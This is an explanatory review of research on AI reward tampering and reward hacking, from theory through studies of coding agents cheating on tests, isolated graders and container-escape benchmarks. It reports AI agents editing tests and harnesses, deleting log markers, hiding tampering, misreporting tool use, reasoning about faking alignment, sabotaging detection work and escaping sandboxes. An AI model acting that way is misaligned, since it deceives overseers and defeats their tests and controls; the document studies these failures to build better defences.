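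The agent's experience fits two hypotheses, that the reward is the number on the box and that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. In an account by Cohen and Hutter that The Decoder republished, the reward matches the paper, which rules out the first hypothesis, and the agent then works to control what the camera sees. According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the agent would never stop trying to make that number more secure, because it could always use more energy to protect the camera from damage, including damage by people.

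The argument is strong for agents that have to infer their goal from reward and are free to experiment. A current-reward-function agent can query its reward function, so it doesn't have to guess what the function is. But if that function reads a camera, its designer has in effect chosen the second hypothesis for the agent. Modification-considering value learning starts with safe data that fit both hypotheses equally well. When an exploit later produces a surprising reward, the program avoids the argument's conclusion by discarding the experience that would have taught the agent to value the exploit. This protects the original goal, but it could also block a legitimate lesson if the agent's current estimates are poor.

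Cohen and colleagues review several possible solutions, including imitation learning and agents that care only about the near future, and raise concerns about them. Decoupled approval, an example of the near-future approach, relies on the supervisor to think about the long term, so the agent has less reason to plan to control its future ratings.

### Whether planning consults the current function

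The proofs about incentives assume that an agent's decisions come from its current objective, a link that an agent with access to the objective's callers could break. Schmidhuber states this condition explicitly for the Gödel machine. A routine named `check` looks for a finished proof and then transfers control to the new program, and "there is no other way of calling" that program. This is Anderson's requirement that the check must always be invoked, applied to control flow. If a hardware fault or a bug created another way to call the new program, the machine could run a rewrite that it had never proved useful.

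The pseudocode for current-reward-function optimisation takes a predictive model, the present state and the current reward function, adds up the predicted rewards for each possible policy, and returns the first action of the best policy. The theorem similarly depends on these lines, which do the job of the greenhouse's chooser. If somebody replaces them with the line that always heats, the theorem no longer describes the program.

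Small changes to the code can have the same effect. In decoupled approval, a single line draws the action and the query separately. Uesato and colleagues note that if this line sets the query equal to the action, their algorithm becomes the standard one, which rewards tampering. They also adapted the method to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. That version converged on tampering when it left out a correction for how often the agent asks about each action.

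The assumption is less circular than it may seem. If the first version of a realistic agent consults its utility function and every later edit is its own decision, the proof covers each new version in turn. The agent has a reason to make sure its code keeps consulting the utility function, because it expects a worse future otherwise. But Everitt, Filan and colleagues explicitly exclude changes made by anyone else and assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its own edits. An intruder, a faulty update or a misjudged improvement can still disconnect the utility function from the agent's choices. Barriers therefore complement good incentives, because they can stop changes that the agent did not want or did not understand, while incentives can discourage it from tampering deliberately.

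### Whether a trained network has a separate objective

All of these designs also assume that the agent has an objective to consult. Everitt and colleagues had to build one into their experiment by training separate estimates for rocks and diamonds, with the current reward description determining which one the agent maximised. Many trained networks have no separate objective. In decoupled approval, for example, the rating only affects how far the network's parameters move during training, and the finished network chooses its actions without it. The network may have learned something that works like a goal, but that goal would be spread across its weights, so a designer would have no single component to put in read-only storage.

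Everitt and colleagues say they address only outer alignment, the question of whether the training process has the right target. Current-reward-function optimisation does not settle inner alignment, the question of whether a trained network that pursues goals of its own has acquired that target.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought and behaviour came before it. These need not include any thought about reward, so Turner thinks people are wrong to picture a trained agent as wanting it. For example, if the CoastRunners boat happens to circle early in training and scores points, training makes circling more likely, whether or not the network represents points. Conversely, offering a strong chess program a reward for marching its king towards the enemy pawns may change nothing, because the program never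 makes the move and so never receives the reward.

An agent might understand that tampering would bring reward and decline to do it. A monk can believe that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because it would change what he cares about. If trained agents are like this, the argument of Cohen and colleagues applies to an ideal reward-seeker that training may never produce.

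One reply is that the agent's deeper motives may not matter. Suppose an agent plays video games because it enjoys competition, but keeps revising what it counts as success to fit the rewards it receives, and then pursues that. It will behave like an agent that wants reward, and an advanced one will probably work out where the reward comes from. This argument is persuasive for agents that keep adjusting their goals to fit the reward, but weaker for a network whose training has ended or whose goals became fixed before it understood how its training worked.

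A second reply is that even if Turner's account is right, we should still expect tampering, because an agent with any lasting goal has a reason to control the process that could change that goal. Turner's essay quotes the researcher Quintin Pope as saying that an AI would probably want control of the reward button, if only to prevent unwelcome changes to its values. Pope regards this as seeking power rather than reward. Designing an agent to gain nothing from a higher score would not remove this motive.

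Turner's account also allows a simpler route to tampering. If an agent happens to find a way to alter its score during training and receives a high reward for doing so, training will make that behaviour more likely, as it did with the boat's circling.

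## What AI agents have done when they could reach their graders

Language-model agents often write software on the same machine as the tests that grade it, so researchers can observe what agents do when they can reach their graders. Reported cheating rates range from 0% to 100% of runs on a task. The rates vary partly because models differ and partly because many studies use the term "reward hacking" for three different acts.

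Suppose an agent has to write a new controller for the greenhouse, and a test program tries the controller at three sample temperatures. The agent could exploit this weak test by writing code that gives the right answers only at those temperatures. It could edit the test to change which answers count as right. Or it could leave the test unchanged and alter how it runs or how its result is recorded, so that the failing case never runs or a failure appears as a pass. Making the test read-only prevents only the second method.

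### How often each act occurs

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives the most useful breakdown. The team trained a model called Qwen-Turbo to fix real bugs from GitHub and rewarded it when its fix passed a set of tests. An automated reviewer then searched the records of the model's work for seven behaviours that could earn a pass without honest debugging. The model passed in 60 per cent of all runs.

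| Act | Qwen Team's category | Share of runs | Share of those runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a weak test | Visible-test overfitting: code specialised to the tests the agent can see | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Exploiting a weak test | Evaluator-aware patching: choosing a fix by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test | Test-oracle tampering: changing tests or expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
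| Changing how the test runs | Evaluation-harness tampering: changing settings, time limits or the selection of tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Finding the answer | Repository-history mining: searching the project's past for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Finding the answer | External fix lookup: searching outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Finding the answer | Solution artifact retrieval: obtaining the finished fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

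The Qwen Team groups these behaviours differently, by whether the environment left an opening or the agent went looking for one. When the behaviours are grouped by act instead, the agents changed the conditions of the test more than twice as often as they changed the test itself. The boundary between these two categories is not sharp. Marking a test to be skipped counts as tampering with the test, while changing which tests are selected counts as tampering with the harness, the code that runs them, but either can keep a test from running.

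METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contains clearer examples of a model interfering with the code and data around a scorer. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a range of programming and research tasks. In various runs, o3 found a reference answer the scorer had already computed, interfered with the timing of its own code, changed how the software compared two answers, and substituted another evaluator while the program was running. Most of these acts would have been possible even if the scorer's file had been in read-only storage.

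An agent can also falsify what the scorer measures. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that o3 hacked the environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs. Editing the board file leaves the rules of chess unchanged, so it is input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terms.

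Evidence from ordinary use is much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier put 217 of them under reward hacking, 87 under metric spoofing and 45 under test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, one complaint can fall under several headings, and people who had no trouble had no reason to report anything. The collection suggests that false measurements occur outside benchmarks, but it can't show how often.

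### Counting acts and counting successes

In the Qwen Team's table, agents tampered with the harness in 8.3 per cent of runs, and 41.5 per cent of those runs passed. So about 3.4 per cent of all runs involved tampering and passed, and some of those may have passed on merit. Counting only successful tampering would therefore give less than half the rate of counting all tampering. The low success rate may mean that the team's earlier precautions were working, as the team believes, or that agents tamper more when they are already failing.

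The same team reports that a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour in 37.8 per cent of runs by a later version of Qwen-Turbo on three standard sets of programming tasks, and that 28.6 per cent of all runs were both suspicious and successful. These flags mostly concern looking up answers, so the figures do not measure how often the model tampered with the grader.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) counts a run as a hack if the agent writes in a fixed answer instead of computing one, or if it edits a test file, even when its solution is correct. Gomez had good reason to ignore the test results, because the study's nine problems had defective checkers that rejected valid solutions or relied on wrong data. Each of eight models attempted each problem five times, and 85 of the 360 runs (23.6 per cent) were hacks. Fifty involved fixed answers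 and 35 involved edited test files.

The 23.6 per cent figure is not an estimate for coding in general, because Gomez screened 14 models and kept only those that hacked at least 8 per cent of the time. On nine control problems with sound checkers, the rates were close to zero.

The choice of denominator can affect the reported cheating rate even more. Michael Kouremetis of the security firm Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and had all 1,518 records audited individually. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the evaluation software. Earlier, similar audits found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all logs and 3.4 per cent of successful ones. The models and the audits also differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the denominator.

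*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers models several shortcuts during longer tasks, including skipping a check, inferring the answer from nearby data and tampering with functions used in the evaluation. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Each rate counts these shortcuts together, although they call for different defences.

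### Anthropic's 2024 experiment

The first measurements of how often a language model alters its own reward function found very low rates. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a series of training environments, each offering a more serious way to cheat than the last. In the earliest, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished. In the final environment, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the code that computed its reward, but did not train it on that environment.

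The model altered its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. In seven of those trials, it also changed a file to hide what it had done. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never tried to alter its reward function in 100,000 trials. Training the model to be less sycophantic reduced the tampering substantially but did not end it. The usual training for harmlessness made no significant difference.

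The experiment shows that milder gaming can generalise to tampering that nobody rewarded. Anthropic made no claim about realistic settings, and the experiment provides very little evidence of how often models of that time would have tampered in normal use, because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private space for planning.

### METR's findings in 2025

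A year later METR saw such behaviour without having trained for it. o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of harder research tasks, and METR found it in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests that the difference may arise because the model could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being able to read the scoring function.

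METR's rates are probably too low. On RE-Bench, its staff looked for improbably high scores and then read every run of the tasks where they found them. That does not work on HCAST, where scores cannot exceed 1, so METR used another model to flag suspicious runs. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, both found the same two cases, but each missed cases that the other found.

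Ignorance explains little of the behaviour. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. (On some other tasks, it reliably thought that its conduct was fine.) METR also tested whether added instructions would reduce cheating on one task. It ran each version 20 times and recorded how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces the results. The rate was 80 per cent with the original instructions, 95 per cent when METR asked for methods the designer had probably intended, 80 per cent when it asked the model not to cheat, and 70 per cent when it asked the model not to reward hack. The differences mean little with only 20 runs per version, but the model still planned to cheat in most runs when asked not to.

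### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to the agent at the centre of the privilege-level argument, because it is designed to rewrite its own supporting code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who built it, noticed that its agents sometimes reported having run a tool, such as a set of tests, when they had not. They asked the system to fix this. To measure progress, they made real tool use leave markers in the log, and a detection function used the markers to find false reports.

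One of the resulting agents got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, although the researchers had told the system not to change the markers. The detection function still worked as designed but no longer received the evidence it needed. This resembles H59's false entries in EURISKO's records, but unlike EURISKO, this system could program well enough to rewrite the surrounding code.

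Zhang, Hu and colleagues caught the change because the system keeps a human-readable history of every modification. Their case study does not report how often this happens, but it is a rare published example of a self-modifying agent defeating an objective by editing the code that supplied the objective's input. The edit arose from the ordinary search for a higher score.

### Reward hacking in production training

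In the METR and Palisade tests, nothing the agent did could change its training. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when this kind of cheating is rewarded during training. They took a model already trained on documents describing several ways to cheat, and trained it further on programming environments from Anthropic's real training process that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to interfere with how the tests ran, how answers were compared or how results were reported, without changing the tests themselves.

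When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in settings unrelated to programming tests. When asked to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. In roughly half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned. Ordinary safety training corrected its behaviour in conversation but not in longer tasks as an agent.

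Changing the wording of the training instructions had a much larger effect. When the instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat but mostly did not go on to the wider misbehaviour. Models that cheated at much the same rate could therefore have quite different dispositions, which makes it hard to infer a model's motives from how often it cheats.

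MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments where cheating would work, so their experiment shows what can follow from reward hacking but not how often it arises unaided. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions further Anthropic research from August 2026 with a similar result.

### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had a model answer a question and grade its own answer from 0 to 1, then trained it with that grade as the reward.

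In their theoretical argument, honest work earns at most *r* per step, where *r* is below 1, and manipulation always earns 1. If γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before, an agent that always manipulates collects 1/(1 − γ) in total, the maximum possible. Each honest step earns at least 1 − *r* less than manipulation would, and nothing later can make up the loss. Manipulation is therefore better at every step, however patient the agent is.

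Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In the first, the reward came from an external measure of accuracy and the model did not grade itself. In the second, the model graded itself but its grade did not affect training. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward. The tasks were classifying film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles, with 500 rounds of training each.

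When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward, both were about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy reached 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews, where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

Some of that gap has nothing to do with reward, since models whose grades did not count still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. The external measure, ROUGE, counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary can score poorly and a fair self-grade might look inflated. Comparing the two self-grading conditions avoids this problem, because they differ only in whether the grade controls the reward, and the effect is still large. A model can also inflate its grades while still doing the work, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75.

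The design gave these models control of the grader, so they did not have to discover how to reach it. Africa and Ting also warn that separating the grade from the reward may not stop a more capable model from inflating its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

### How cheating spreads between agents

In the largest study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The study concerns how agents pass visible tests, not whether they alter them. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or write code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

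Agents working alone broke the rule 7 per cent of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent of agents broke it in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

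When agents saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Agents may copy cheats both because the record can suggest that cheating is allowed and because it shows how to do it.

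Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents, those with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time and the rest 2 per cent, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, most of all before the record contained an accepted cheat.

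Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If a designer protects the scorer but leaves a flawed test inside it, the study gives a reason to expect that a cheat discovered by one agent will spread to others.

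### Lower rates in late 2026

In December 2026 several outlets reported that newer models cheat less. One was TechRadar, in Cawley's (2026) *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, which also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from Gray Swan and from Faisal's account of the results.

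| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

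OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Four models with downloadable weights had rates between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent. The clearest signs of improvement are between models from the same company. The rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5, and from 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent for the Gemini 4 models. The uncertainty is considerable, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

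Gray Swan's definition covers more than tampering with graders. It also includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space on a shared machine deleted a large file that another team was using. The headline rate therefore can't show whether tampering with graders has become rarer.

The decline has not been steady either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports on METR's testing of an OpenAI model released earlier in 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which found that every model tested tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity exercises some of the time. The rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The institute counted attempts, and it regards its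 counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some.

### Motives, training environments and awareness of tests

A lower rate of cheating could mean that newer models care less about getting a high score by any means. The best evidence for this is behavior such as Opus 5.5's reporting of the faulty test in Vaid's study, which a model that held back only out of caution would have had no reason to do. Vaid did not tell the agents to expect a reward for reporting, and they could see a working example of the cheat, so Opus 5.5 probably didn't hold back because the cheat was hard to write. But this evidence covers only one model and one kind of task.

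When Gomez gave agents a tool for reporting defects and a written policy against hacking, the hacking rate fell from 23.6 to 5.3 per cent, with no detectable loss in problems solved. Six of the eight models stopped hacking altogether, and agents did not hack in 98.7 per cent of the runs in which they filed a report. These results suggest that agents facing an impossible test often cheated because they had no alternative, rather than from a settled wish to cheat. The remaining hacks are less reassuring for protecting a grader, because 15 of the 19 involved edited test files. All 19 came from two Gemini models.

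METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks, or to seem to finish them, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power. These findings also fit Turner's account, in which reward strengthens habits, better than they fit the idea of an agent planning to seize control of its reward. A strong habit of finishing tasks can still do damage. In an AI Security Institute exercise that a mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. OpenAI's agents went further in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

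Changes in training can produce a fall as large as the one Gray Swan's figures suggest. The Qwen Team added a monitor to its training that penalised suspicious ways of obtaining information, and updated the list of suspicious patterns as new ones appeared. Runs that triggered the monitor fell from 37.8 to 1.3 per cent, and runs that triggered it and passed fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent. Runs that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent. The two kinds of pass together fell from 68.8 to 61.1 per cent, so a developer who looked only at the total pass rate would have thought the monitored model was worse.

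But the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so a model that had learned to cheat in ways the monitor did not recognise would have produced the same improvement. METR had warned of this in 2025, citing experiments in which models under strong pressure learned to get around a monitor. It recommended repairing the exploited scoring function instead of punishing the model, and said that if blatant hacking disappeared, evaluators would need to look harder. The AI Security Institute found no link between cheating and capability, and concludes that training methods largely determine how much a model cheats. Better training is therefore a plausible cause of the decline, but Gray Swan's rates don't show what the developers changed.

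Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. The most direct evidence is a small experiment by a LessWrong contributor, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The experiment put models in an environment built to offer a chance to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

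Fable 5.2 also cheated less than its predecessor without the line telling it about the test, so that line cannot be the whole explanation. But a model that responds this strongly to being told about a test may also respond when it only suspects one, and then no test can measure how it behaves unobserved. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative and later withdrew a stronger title.

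Instructions also changed behaviour in the recent study by Kouremetis, where increasingly severe warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. In four models, though, a warning made cheating more common. And although the total fell, some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the evaluation system, a greater threat to the grader.

Asking the models helps little in choosing between these explanations. The AI Security Institute found that they called their cheating wrong less than half the time when asked, and often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs, and its explanations in the flagged runs were so convincing that the graders seemed to have made mistakes. Closer inspection showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code.

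## How isolation has held up against AI agents

A low cheating rate is weak evidence that a barrier works, because cheating rates vary widely with the model, the task and the instructions. Studies that keep the agents and tasks the same and change only the protection give better evidence, and several from 2026 do this or come close.

### Two evaluators for the same programs

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, graded the same AI-written programs with a leaky evaluator and a strict one. The leaky evaluator puts its test file in the same directory as the agent's files and runs pytest, a Python testing tool. Pytest runs the agent's code and loads settings files that the agent left there, so a submission can interfere with its own test. The strict evaluator loads the solution in a separate process without pytest,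 calls the required function itself on the same inputs, converts each answer to text and compares that text with the expected answer.

| Tampering | Why the leaky evaluator accepts it | What stops it in the strict evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The submission ends the test run early and signals success | Pytest's closing signal counts as the result | Every input needs a returned answer, and a missing answer is a failure |
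| The submission returns an object that claims to equal anything | The comparison uses the object's own rule for equality | The evaluator compares text, so the object's rule never applies |
| A settings file makes failed tests appear as passes | Pytest loads the file and follows it | The evaluator never loads the file |

Both evaluators use the same inputs and expected answers, and none of the three kinds of tampering changes them. The caller has to determine when the test is over, compare the answers and report the result. The strict evaluator does all of this itself, while the leaky evaluator leaves part of it to files that the agent wrote.

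Hu and colleagues trained four small open models, rewarding them mainly for passing the leaky evaluator. When the instructions described the three kinds of tampering, the models' pass rate under the leaky evaluator rose, while their pass rate under the strict one stayed near zero. Telling the models not to tamper delayed and reduced the tampering but did not prevent it.

The experiment used the strict evaluator only for auditing, not for training, so it can't show what the models would have learned if the strict verdict had been their reward. The strict evaluator also can't make up for weak tests. In a version of the experiment where the models had learned about the testing software from earlier training documents, two of them passed some strict tests, mostly by hard-coding the expected answers.

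### Writable and locked evaluators

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had agents improve machine-learning programs that assess credit risk, classify images or judge the sentiment of a text. Each workspace contained a script that measured the program's accuracy on test data. The agents worked under four levels of protection. With no protection, they could edit the script, and their training code could read the test data. With a locked evaluator, they could still edit the script, but the score came from a clean copy outside the workspace. The third level left the script unprotected but stopped the training code from reading the test data, and the fourth combined the two defences.

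| Protection | Scripted attack on the evaluator succeeded | Scripted attempt to read test data succeeded | Agents' own tampering with the evaluator succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Locked evaluator | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks measured what was possible. In the other runs, the agents had only an ordinary instruction to improve the score, and the logs recorded no attempts to read the test data. The tampering rate was 50 per cent with both language models in the study. The runs were split evenly between two agent designs, so one design may account for all of the tampering.

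The zeros for the locked evaluator show that the lock worked, but not that it would resist a strong attacker. The score was computed from a copy that the agent couldn't reach, so editing another copy could not change it. Atinafu and Cohen also excluded attacks on the operating system, which might have reached the clean copy. The two models they tested, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, were far weaker than current ones.

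Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by 25 to 31 per cent. In control runs where the agent made no edits, the combined defences added only about 2 per cent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the additional evaluations and trusted checks that an active agent triggers.

### Which barriers would have stopped past exploits

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, compared a wider range of protections. They identified 419 exploits in public records of agents working on three benchmarks, then worked out which of them each of six protections would have made impossible by itself. They considered four weaknesses that isolation might remove:

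- the agent can see hidden material, such as the answers;
- the agent can change something the grader trusts;
- material that the agent was not supposed to submit gets into the grading;
- the score comes from a source under the agent's control.

| Protection | Share of affected tasks it would have fixed |
|---|---|
| Grader in a separate environment | 82 to 95% for each of the four weaknesses |
| Grader's files hidden until grading | Nearly as many as a separate environment for hidden material |
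| Agent confined to an account without special privileges | About half for hidden material and for changes to what the grader trusts |
| Read-only task files | About a third for changes to what the grader trusts |
| Restrictions on requests to the operating system | 2% |
| No network access | 2% |

The figure for read-only files comes closest to directly measuring how much it helps to make an objective uneditable. Even then, agents could still change the grader's software environment, write through a service that was already running, or put the exploit in the submitted work. A separate environment did much better because it also put most of the grader's surroundings out of the agent's reach.

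Two weaknesses survived all six protections. Some graders treated a crash or a missing result as a pass, and some had criteria that accepted the wrong thing. Zheng and colleagues describe two cases in which an isolated grader gave undeserved full marks. In one, an agent that had to prove a theorem submitted a file that switched off a check in the proof software. The grader rebuilt the proof from scratch, as intended, but the submitted file could still change how strictly the proof was checked. In the other, an agent that had to work out which records belonged to the same customer found the hidden answers on the internet and rearranged them into the required format. Another agent did the same task honestly and received the same score, because the grader checked only the finished file.

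These percentages describe past exploits by agents that did not face the protection. An agent that found one route closed might have looked for another, so the benefit could be smaller.

### The safeguards in sudo L7

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks from the company Surge AI. The grader is an AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which reads the record of the work done by the agent being graded, inspects and runs the code, and decides whether the work meets each of a list of criteria. It grades in the same container where that agent has been working for up to five hours, so the benchmark needs several smaller safeguards in place of a separate environment. A useful way to sort them is by Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, which must be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to analyse completely.

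| Safeguard | What it achieves | Anderson's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The grading criteria enter the container only after the agent's turn ends | The agent can neither read nor alter them | Tamper-proof |
| The benchmark stops any processes the agent left running, before and after grading | The agent's programs can't interfere with the grader | Tamper-proof |
| The grader ignores instruction files and automatic scripts left in the workspace | The agent can't use them to give the grader orders | Tamper-proof |
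| The benchmark checks a fingerprint of the grader's program file against the official release | A substituted grader shows up | Tamper-proof |
| The benchmark records suspicious signs, such as altered system software or a reward file that already exists | Some tampering leaves evidence | Tamper-proof, by detection only |
| The grade comes from the grader's own output, not from a file the agent could modify | A grade requires a run of the grader | Always invoked |
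| The step that collects the agent's edits does not trust the project's version-control settings | The agent can't use those settings to hide an edit from the grader | Always invoked |
| The agent and the grader can connect only to the servers that run their models | The agent can't look up answers | None, because it protects secrecy |

For most tasks, the benchmark also runs the project's own tests, but it gives the results to the grader as evidence and never uses them as the score. An agent that rewrites a test to make it pass gains little, because the grader receives the rewritten test along with the result. The benchmark repeats any attempt that produces no valid grade, and excludes it from the results if the repeats also fail. A crash therefore never counts as a pass, which avoids one of the two weaknesses that Zheng and colleagues found isolation could not remove.

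No safeguard in the list meets the third requirement, because the grader is a large language model inside a coding tool, which nobody can analyse completely. Heiner and colleagues offer statistical evidence instead. Three other AI models that they considered as graders agreed with a human engineer on 85 or 86 per cent of verdicts, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85 per cent. An internal comparison put GPT-6 Sol on a par with other leading graders. This is good evidence of ordinary accuracy, but it does not measure how well the grader performs when an agent is trying to mislead it. The grader reads the agent's messages, code and test output, any of which could contain misleading material. The benchmark puts tags around test output so that the grader will not mistake it for instructions, but this works only if the grader heeds the tags.

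The checking program also runs in the agent's container, whereas ordinary attestation relies on a protected part of the machine. The sudo L7 design isolates its grading tools from the workspace, which helps, but the container still has to be trustworthy. Heiner and colleagues report no tampering rates, so it is hard to judge how well the safeguards work in practice.

### Escaping from containers

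Most of these protections assume that the agent can't break out of its container. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues tested this assumption for the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026). They built 18 tasks, each with a known weakness in the container or the software around it. In each task, the agent had to read a file outside the container. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped would still be confined. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

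| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

The best models did well on tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour. They succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at the middle of five difficulty levels, and never at the top two. These results were out of date within two months of publication. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts.

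Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit for the earlier models. In the original tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so the higher limit probably explains some of the improvement. The model still failed 14 attempts. In all 14, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because an exploit had crashed it. Marchand and colleagues count these crashes as failures because a crash in a real system would attract attention and cut the agent off.

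The researchers planted a weakness in each container, told the agent to escape and did not monitor it, so the results do not show that these models can escape from every container. A container with careful settings and up-to-date software would have none of the planted weaknesses. But real settings contain mistakes, and so did the benchmark's. During development, the models found four unintended ways out, two of which relied on default login details for the virtual machine.

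Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary container as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a virtual machine at minimum, with a container inside it for further protection. The study did not cover escapes from virtual machines, attacks through hardware side channels or attempts to persuade the operators.

### New flaws and faster repairs

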